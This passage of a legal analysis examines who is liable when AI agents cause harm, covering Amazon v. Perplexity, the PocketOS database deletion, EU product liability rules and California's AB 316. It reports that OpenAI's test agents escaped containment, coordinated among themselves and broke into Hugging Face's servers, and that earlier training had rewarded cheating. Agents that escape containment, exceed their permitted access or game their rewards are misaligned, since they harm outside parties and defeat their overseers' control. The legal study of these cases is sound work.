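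Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Amazon also noted that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

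The court decided that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), which left the user or Perplexity as the one who had accessed Amazon. It held that the user had done so, with the Assistant's help, and that sending instructions to the Assistant did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. Because the same law also creates crimes, the court resolved doubts against liability. It worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

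Under the ruling, if the Assistant orders six televisions for a user who wanted one, the user is still the one who entered Amazon's computers. The ruling does not settle whether the user must keep the televisions, whether Amazon must take them back, or whether Perplexity must pay for the mistake. Those questions depend on contracts, consumer law and negligence law, and the judges expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could "avoid liability for the Assistant's actions" in other contexts.

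A company that wins this point can still lose on other claims, as an earlier case shows. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, which had copied public LinkedIn profiles, in a dispute over the same anti-hacking law. Ropes & Gray points out that a lower court then found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

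The August ruling could also make users easier targets. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's right to control its site through its user terms. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to users, not to companies like Perplexity. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where users stand if Perplexity is "off the hook". Amazon has little reason to sue its shoppers, but it could close their accounts.

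The decision will influence other courts because it is the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under this law. But the court only had to predict whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available so far. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers worked. The ruling relied on a description of those servers, so different evidence could change the result.

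Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that an AI company might instead be the one accessing a website if its servers contacted the site directly or if it had more control over the agent. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises AI companies to avoid direct connections. Following this advice would reduce a vendor's legal risk without making its agent any less likely to place a wrong order.

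The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, complained that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator (here Perplexity, not the user) "answers for what its agent does", according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). That uncertainty existed before the ruling. Goldman recalls a copyright case in which the court treated the customers of a remote video recorder, not the company running it, as making the copies because they had pressed the button. In another case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software that, as Goldman understands the facts, brokers ran themselves. He expects courts to examine how much an AI vendor helps its users, with no clear line at which the vendor becomes responsible.

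### Who was missing from each case

All four courts looked for a person or company behind the software's actions, but this did not always count against the company that supplied the software. Air Canada lost because its chatbot could not be held responsible in the airline's place. Perplexity won partly because the court found that its Assistant could not "access" anything and that a user had done so.

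| Case | Whom the court looked to | Role | Who was not sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada, which offered the chatbot | Deployer | Any outside company that built the chatbot |
| Munich | Google, which presented the summary | Model developer, vendor and deployer | The websites behind the summary |
| Mobley | Workday, which allegedly did the employers' screening | Vendor | The employers |
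| Amazon v. Perplexity | The user, who directed the Assistant | Operator | The user |

Courts usually looked to whoever had presented the software to the claimant or given it instructions. Mobley is the exception. The court there relied on the work that employers had allegedly handed over to Workday, which neither dealt with Mobley as a customer nor decided which jobs to fill. These are only four cases, from three countries and under four bodies of law, so they do not establish a common rule. But they offer little support to a company that blames its software, and a California statute in force since January 2026 bars a similar defence.

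No court appears to have published a judgment that divides liability for an AI agent's mistake among a model developer, a tool provider and a deployer, though a lower court may have done so in an unreported case. The Ninth Circuit said in August 2026 that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The pending suits against OpenAI could lead to rulings on a developer's share.

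Such judgments may stay rare. Claimants usually sue the company that is easiest to reach, leaving that company to pursue the others. Many vendors' contracts also send disputes to private arbitration. HaystackID, which handles electronic evidence for lawyers, warns that the records of an agent's actions can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI company's systems. A court cannot easily assign the model a share of the blame if nobody can show what input the model received.

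The existing rulings would only partly resolve a dispute over the PocketOS failure. A car rental firm that lost its bookings could cite Moffatt to argue that PocketOS, which sold it the service, cannot blame an AI agent for the failure. If PocketOS had to pay, it would want to recover some of the money from Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway. It might cite Mobley to argue that a vendor is more than a supplier of software, but Mobley concerned a discrimination statute and would apply only by analogy. None of the four decisions offers a way to weigh the model's deletion of the volume against Railway's lack of a deletion delay or the key that PocketOS left on its own computer.

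## Lawsuits against model developers over what their agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. PocketOS could blame several suppliers for its deleted database, but in this case OpenAI was the developer, deployer and operator. It trained the models, built the software around them, set the task and supervised the run.

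OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It intended each agent to attack a practice target alone, without access to the open internet. Instead, about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The figures are estimates, partly because the investigators used "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

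According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in JFrog software that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI could cite those flaws in its defense, but neither Hugging Face nor JFrog had chosen to test hacking agents where the agents could exploit them.

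### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. The unnamed parties are placeholders that let the state add defendants later. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC, this appears to be the first lawsuit by a US state over the break-in.

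California relies on two laws. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and lets the state demand that the interference stop.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California has yet to prove any of its claims. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, without protections that it includes in released models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring, then obstructed the state's investigation.

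One allegation conflicts with OpenAI's account. California writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI was late on either account, because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but its monitoring failed more seriously if it learned of the loss of control only from Hugging Face.

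The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap could support the claim that OpenAI misled people, but it is weaker evidence of harm. "Loss of control" could describe anything from a brief breach of a test's rules to an attack on a stranger, so the total does not show how many outsiders suffered.

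California wants court orders to end the alleged practices and nuisance, restitution of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. But courts can count far more violations when a company has misled people. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson with a $302 million penalty for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated by counting individual communications. OpenAI could therefore face larger penalties for its statements about its tests than for the tests themselves.

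The nuisance claim could also be expensive. California courts ordered three companies to pay for the removal of lead paint from older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Those companies had knowingly promoted a hazard that remained in people's walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over and left nothing to remove. California answers that further attacks have come to light and that OpenAI's testing remains a threat to any computer connected to the internet.

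According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of attorneys general from other states called on OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

None of these remedies would directly compensate Hugging Face for its losses. Civil penalties go to the government, and restitution returns money that a defendant took, but OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face. Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim for damages. In July its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

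According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have recognised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

Four nonprofits have taken the wider approach. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that AI agents got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote data, among other acts. They want an injunction rather than money. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money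 or property.

### The missing intent in anti-hacking law

A person who deliberately broke into Hugging Face would probably have committed a federal crime. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) observes that the law is much less clear when an agent does it and no human gave the order.

A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Amazon used against Perplexity, would be difficult because the act's main break-in provisions require the defendant to have acted "intentionally". OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack a practice target, but nothing published so far shows that any staff member intended an attack on Hugging Face.

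In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers, and he had written the program to do that. OpenAI's case differs on intent because it built its test to keep the agents in.

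OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning about the attack, including the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized." The sentence would be powerful evidence of intent if a human hacker had written it. But an AI model is not a person in law, so a court would have to look for intent among OpenAI's employees.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors could try to show that employees knew the agents were entering outside systems and let them continue. Carelessness would not be enough, because even the provision on recklessly causing damage requires that the person entered the computer intentionally. The Act also bars civil suits over the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". California's own anti-hacking law requires a person to act "knowingly", so it largely excludes carelessness too.

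As the law stands, a developer has a better defence if its agents attacked someone without any human's knowledge than if an employee was watching and allowed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who studies AI liability, has warned about this gap, and legislators have proposed bills to close it. OpenAI describes the break-in as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That description helps OpenAI under the anti-hacking law but helps little against a claim of negligence, which concerns what people failed to prevent.

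### Was OpenAI careless?

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack would be central evidence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
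| 5 July | An internal service under an intruder's administrator-level control | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | No new alert reported | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not notice | OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

Foreseeability looks like the strongest part of the case. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service, so the company could reasonably have expected more agents to escape and interfere with someone else's systems. It did not need to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

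OpenAI has two answers. The first is that the agents used flaws nobody had known about, and that the company had fixed the problems it did understand before it resumed testing. This is somewhat persuasive, because a careful company can still miss an unknown flaw. The second is that its leaders lacked information that others in the company had. This is less persuasive, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but adds that it is judging with hindsight, which a court should not do.

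American courts sometimes decide what care was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a week's pause in testing would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and a break-in would have cost outsiders $60 million. If the chance of a break-in during that week was 5%, the expected loss was $3 million and OpenAI should have paused. If the chance was 2%, the expected loss was $1.2 million and OpenAI could reasonably have continued. Nobody has published real figures for the cost of a pause or the expected loss, but each ignored warning would support a higher estimate of the chance of a break-in.

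California emphasises that OpenAI removed protections from the models. OpenAI says it disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. This is a sensible reason to let a model attack a practice target, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack, but it does not justify weak barriers around the test. A company that removes restraints from a model has more reason to build strong containment around it.

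Showing that other developers had similar failures would not be a complete defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried them. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The AI industry's standards are open to the same criticism. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

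Even if OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face might not recover its losses. If Hugging Face spent money mainly on investigators and staff time, OpenAI could argue that the loss was purely financial. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses could not recover income lost when a gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face could answer that the agents had entered its own machines. How a court would treat copied data and stolen credentials is uncertain.

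Weil identifies a broader weakness in negligence law in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts usually ask whether a company neglected a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. Negligence law fits the break-in better than it would fit many AI accidents, because the record contains a specific decision to let a test continue. If agents caused harm without warning, a victim might not be able to identify anything the developer should have done differently.

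### Is a model a defective product?

Under product liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness but would have to show that the model or agent was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods, and software companies often argue that they provide a service or publish speech.

The best-known test of that argument is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app. She sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided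 whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

*Garcia* may help people harmed by agents more than people harmed by chatbots. A chatbot's words can be hard to separate from its design, and American law strongly protects speech. When an agent copies private files, the victim is complaining about an action, so it is harder for the developer to argue that the case is about ideas.

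Florida has since used the product theory in its own lawsuit, filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. The suit concerns ChatGPT's alleged harm to users and the public, not break-ins by agents. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes treating ChatGPT as a product and a public nuisance as "an unusual legal approach". The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". The suit shows that a state is willing to argue these theories, but it is not evidence that they will succeed.

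California's courts have grouped several private lawsuits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The judge's order only brings complex cases together so that courts can manage them efficiently, and the name is not a ruling on product liability. McGuireWoods (2025), an American law firm, described the legal theories in one such case as "untested".

Hugging Face would have a more basic problem, because OpenAI had not sold anybody the model that did most of the damage. California's strict liability rule, which dates from a 1963 case about a power tool, applies to products that a maker places on the market. OpenAI describes the main model in the attack as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". Hugging Face would have a better argument if a customer's agent had carried out the attack. It would not need to have bought the product itself, because California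 has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969.

The plaintiff would then need to show a defect. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers.

OpenAI has supplied some evidence for a safer alternative. It wrote in a heading of its technical report that guardrails it already uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The break-in lasted days, so an early alert would have given staff time to act, though detection alone would not have stopped the agents. A monitor could also have watched for attacks outside the test without preventing the models from attacking the practice target.

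That argument concerns the containment around the model, whereas a claim that the model itself was defective would need evidence about its training. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had increasingly rewarded complex forms of cheating, which "may have contributed" to the later attack. A victim could argue that a safer design would not have rewarded such cheating. Proving this would require records that only OpenAI holds, and probably an expert who could show that different training would have worked at a reasonable cost.

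### If another company had deployed the agent

Suppose a freight company builds its own agent on a model that it buys from a developer. A manager tells the agent to find out what a rival charges, gives it unrestricted internet access and turns off the approval step. The agent breaks into the rival's booking system and deletes its records. The rival's claims against the developer would change as follows:

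| Claim against the developer | Compared with the Hugging Face case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Careless supervision | Much weaker | The freight company chose the permissions and was in a position to stop the agent |
| Careless training or failure to warn | Similar, if the developer knew of the danger | The freight company could not inspect the training |
| Defective product | Stronger in one way, weaker in another | The developer sold the model, but the customer removed a safeguard |
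| Public nuisance | Weaker | The developer does not control the customer's continuing use |
| Misleading the public | Largely unchanged | The claim depends on what the developer said about safety |
| Intentional hacking | Still very weak | Any relevant intent would probably be the manager's |

The manager asked the agent for prices and didn't ask it to break in, so the intent gap could protect the freight company too. The company's position would be much worse if the manager had told the agent to get into the system by any means necessary.

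The freight company's carelessness would not automatically excuse the developer. A developer can foresee that some customers will turn off an approval step, especially if it is slow and the switch is easy to find. If the developer had also seen similar break-ins during testing and kept quiet, a court could blame both companies. The claim against the developer would be much weaker if it had clearly warned customers never to run the model without approval.

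Suppose a California court finds both companies negligent, awards the rival $500,000 for its financial losses, and assigns 80% of the fault to the freight company and 20% to the developer. Under California's rule on joint liability, the rival could collect the whole $500,000 from the developer. The developer could then seek $400,000 from the freight company, but would bear that amount itself if the freight company were insolvent.

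The contract could also require the freight company to pay the remaining $100,000, which is the developer's share of the fault. OpenAI's May 2025 business terms, for example, required customers to cover the company against outsiders' claims related to applications the customers built. However, California courts are reluctant to apply a general promise like this when the company seeking protection was actively careless.

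## Laws that fix responsibility whatever the contract says

The freight company and the model developer can agree on how to divide the rival's $500,000, but they cannot make the rival accept less, because it never signed anything. A customer who signed a contract with the company that harmed them has less protection, but some laws override the contract to protect that customer.

The most far-reaching of these laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to a person injured by its defective product. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and expressly lists software as a product.

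### Software as a product

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a computer, inside a machine or in the cloud, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian communications consultant who builds software with AI. The old rules left room to argue that software was not a product. The directive excludes only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

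Liability is strict, so under Article 10 the injured person must prove only a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. To decide this, courts must consider how the product can keep learning after release and how other products used with it are likely to affect it. Both factors are relevant to AI agents, which act through other companies' software.

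The directive does not mention agent vendors or model developers by name, but its definitions place each company in the chain fairly clearly:

| Company | Likely position under the directive | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Manufacturer of the agent | 4(10), 8(1)(a) |
| Model developer | Maker of a component, liable if the model made the agent defective | 4(4), 8(1)(b) |
| Tool provider | Manufacturer of its own software; maker of a component of the agent only if the vendor built or approved the connection | 4(4), 4(5), 8(1) |
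| Deployer | Not liable unless it built the agent, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it | 4(10), 8(2) |
| Importer | Liable alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU | 8(1)(c) |

Under Article 4, a digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. An agent can hardly do anything without its model, so a model developer would have a weak argument that it only sells access to a service and makes no component.

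Two defences in Article 11 could help the developer more. The developer is not liable if the defect came from the agent's design or the vendor's instructions, so it could point to a missing approval step. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. For software, that time includes the whole period in which the developer controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer would therefore struggle to rely on what experts knew at launch if they discovered the flaw a year later, when the developer could still have fixed it.

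Article 8 also treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it or puts it to use. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. The freight company that turned off its agent's approval step would probably not meet this test, because a vendor that supplies a switch should foresee that customers will use it. A firm that retrained a customer-service agent to control boilers and sold it to landlords would probably meet it.

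Deployers that build their own agents may be liable as manufacturers even if they never sell them. The directive also covers products that a business "puts into service", meaning that it uses them commercially without anyone having sold them first, and Article 4 counts a person who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. A removal company that wrote its own scheduling agent could therefore be liable if the agent wiped a customer's files. Januschewsky, by contrast, regards desktop tools built purely for the developer's own use as safe because they never reach the market. Januschewsky is more convincing about a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, since using someone else's product does not make the adviser its manufacturer.

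### Photographs and a database

Suppose a woman pays €20 a month for an agent that organises the files on her home computer. She asks it to remove duplicate pictures, and it deletes 9,000 family photographs, originals included. She has no backup. A recovery firm charges €1,800 to get most of them back.

Under consumer terms like Anthropic's, she could recover roughly €120. Article 15 of the directive removes that limit. Article 6 covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so she can claim the €1,800. The claim would be worth less if she could have downloaded the photographs again for free, because she would have had no material loss. She may also get nothing for the photographs that are permanently lost. The directive leaves compensation for non-material losses to national law, and German law, for example, mostly reserves it for injuries to a person's body, health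 or freedom.

Proving the defect should be easier than in an ordinary lawsuit. Deleting originals after a request to delete duplicates looks like an "obvious malfunction", and Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect when there is one. If her claim is plausible, the court can also order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if they refuse. Disclosure would not help much if the model developer had already deleted its records under a 30-day rule, because Article 9 covers only evidence that a company still has. She would then have to rely on another presumption, for claimants who face excessive technical difficulty but can show that a defect is likely. The companies may rebut any of these presumptions.

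If the model made the agent defective, she can demand the full €1,800 from either the vendor or the developer, because Article 12 allows courts to hold both liable for the whole sum. Neither can reduce its liability by blaming the other, though her own fault could reduce what she receives.

The contracts between the companies matter again once the injured person has been paid, because Article 15 protects only that person and Article 14 leaves claims between the liable companies to national law. Suppose the same flaw costs 10,000 customers €1,800 each, and the vendor pays them €18 million. If the vendor paid the developer €2 million in fees that year, a typical liability cap equal to those fees could leave the vendor to bear the other €16 million. But if the vendor went bankrupt before paying them, the customers could claim directly from the developer, and no cap would apply to them.

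Article 12 of the directive makes an exception that helps small suppliers, according to the law firm Covington (2025). A manufacturer cannot recover from a small company that supplied a defective software component if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule, and the German government explained that ordinary contract law already allows such waivers. The large model developers are too big to benefit from the exception.

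Now suppose the same agent, with the same flaw, deletes the bookings database of a small car rental company in Lyon, which loses €300,000. The company has no claim under the directive:

| Question | Family photographs | Company database |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner claim? (Article 5) | Yes, as a natural person | No, as a company |
| Does the lost data count? (Article 6) | Yes | No, because it was professional data |
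| Does a liability cap apply? | Not against the owner | Yes, subject to national contract law |
| What can the owner recover? | €1,800 | Whatever the contract and ordinary liability law allow |

A sole trader's claim would fail too, because the data would still be professional even though the trader is a natural person. The result is stranger for mixed use, because Article 6 excludes property only if its owner uses it "exclusively" for work, but excludes data with any professional use. If an agent ruined a wedding photographer's laptop, which the family also used, the photographer could claim for the laptop but not for pictures that were also part of the business.

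A family that arrived at the rental company to find no car would have lost money, but nobody had injured them, damaged their property or destroyed their own data. The directive would therefore not have helped PocketOS or the customers stranded by the deletion of its database, even if the deletion had happened in France a year later.

A common justification for excluding businesses from these protections is that they can negotiate their own or buy insurance. That is reasonable for a bank, but much less convincing for a ten-person company that bought an agent on standard terms and has no more influence over those terms than a consumer does.

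### Which countries have adopted it

A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally can't sue a company under it until a national law puts it into effect. All 27 member states are supposed to have such a law in force by 9 December 2026, but many will miss the date. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken only first steps. It found no known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

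Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German parliament passed the law in October, and Januschewsky dates its official publication to 27 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law on 19 November, with a vote planned for the following week, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The law would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late.

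Until a country that has missed the deadline puts the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. That may not be enough to cover software if the old law applies only to physical goods. Januschewsky advises software makers to act as if the new rules already applied, which is sensible for anyone who sells across borders.

National laws will also differ, although Article 3 generally forbids rules stricter or looser than the directive's. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Covington lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. A claim about an AI model could also depend on the threshold for the presumption that helps claimants who face technical difficulty. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold,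 and doubts that the directive permits this.

The new rules apply only to products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text set the date a day later, which would have left products released on 9 December under neither directive, but the EU corrected it in May.) Agents released by then stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products. Courts will probably have to decide which updates do.

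### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong, and divides those duties between a system's developer, or "provider", and its business user, or "deployer".

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the main duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. Providers have heavier duties, including managing risks, testing the system, designing it so that people can oversee it, and writing the instructions for use.

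Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a system it did not build if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that bought a general office agent and set it to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. Article 25 also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies whose tools or components go into it, specifying the information and access each will give.

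The duties in Articles 25 and 26 apply only to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so they would usually not cover an agent that writes code or pays refunds. They are also not yet binding. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical documentation to companies that build on their models.

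A company that breaches its duties can face a large fine without owing its victims anything. Suppose that, after the rules take effect, an employer lets a hiring agent reject applicants with nobody overseeing it. A regulator could fine the employer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money would go to the state. A rejected applicant would have to sue under another law, such as discrimination law, and might have to show that a person overseeing the agent would have decided differently.

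A breach can still help a claimant, because Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive requires a court to presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant can use this presumption against a provider whose system injures someone, but not against a deployer that is not also a manufacturer. It does little for the rejected applicant, because the directive does not cover a lost job.

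The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to fill part of this gap. A claimant would still have had to show that a company was at fault, for example because it had breached a duty under the AI Act. If certain conditions were met, the court would then have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output, and the company would have had to disprove that link. Businesses as well as individuals could have claimed under the directive, so the rental company in Lyon might have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it completed the withdrawal that October. Claims against deployers therefore depend mostly on each country's ordinary liability law.

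### California's ban on blaming the AI

The United States has no equivalent of the Product Liability Directive for software. California has a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defense, when sued, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Suppose a landlord's AI agent books a locksmith for the wrong flat, and the tenant who lives there spends $600 on hotels. The landlord, the agent vendor and the model developer cannot answer the tenant's claim by arguing that the agent made the booking on its own. This restriction applies to a tool provider, such as the locksmith's booking service, only if it developed, modified or used the AI itself.

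AB 316 expressly preserves other defences. The landlord may still argue that the agent did not cause the loss, perhaps because the locksmith misread a correct address. It may also present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company was partly at fault. Even if fault is shared, California's rule on joint liability would still let the tenant collect the whole $600 from the landlord.

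The statute does not by itself make anyone liable, so the tenant must still prove negligence or another recognised claim. It also does not cancel a liability cap between the landlord and the vendor. Simply claiming that the machine acted alone was already a weak argument, and a tribunal rejected a similar one from Air Canada.

AB 316 matters most when a defendant argues that the agent's choice was an independent event that broke the chain between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument when another person does something unexpected. Under AB 316, a company can no longer make it simply because an AI acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. The two arguments overlap heavily, and a good defence lawyer will argue that the harm was unforeseeable. AB 316 leaves intact the general approach Reed and colleagues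 describe, in which people's responsibility for failures of their agents or machines is not absolute and depends on foreseeability and precautions.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, the statute would stop OpenAI from using its description of "dangerous actions that no human directed" as a defence to negligence. The statute would probably not help with a hacking claim, because Hugging Face would still lack the required proof of intent.

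### When an agent's order binds its user

Older American laws deal with agents that make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, which has its own statute. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary counts acts done through a person's electronic agent as that person's own.

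The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. It bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is legally attributable to that person.

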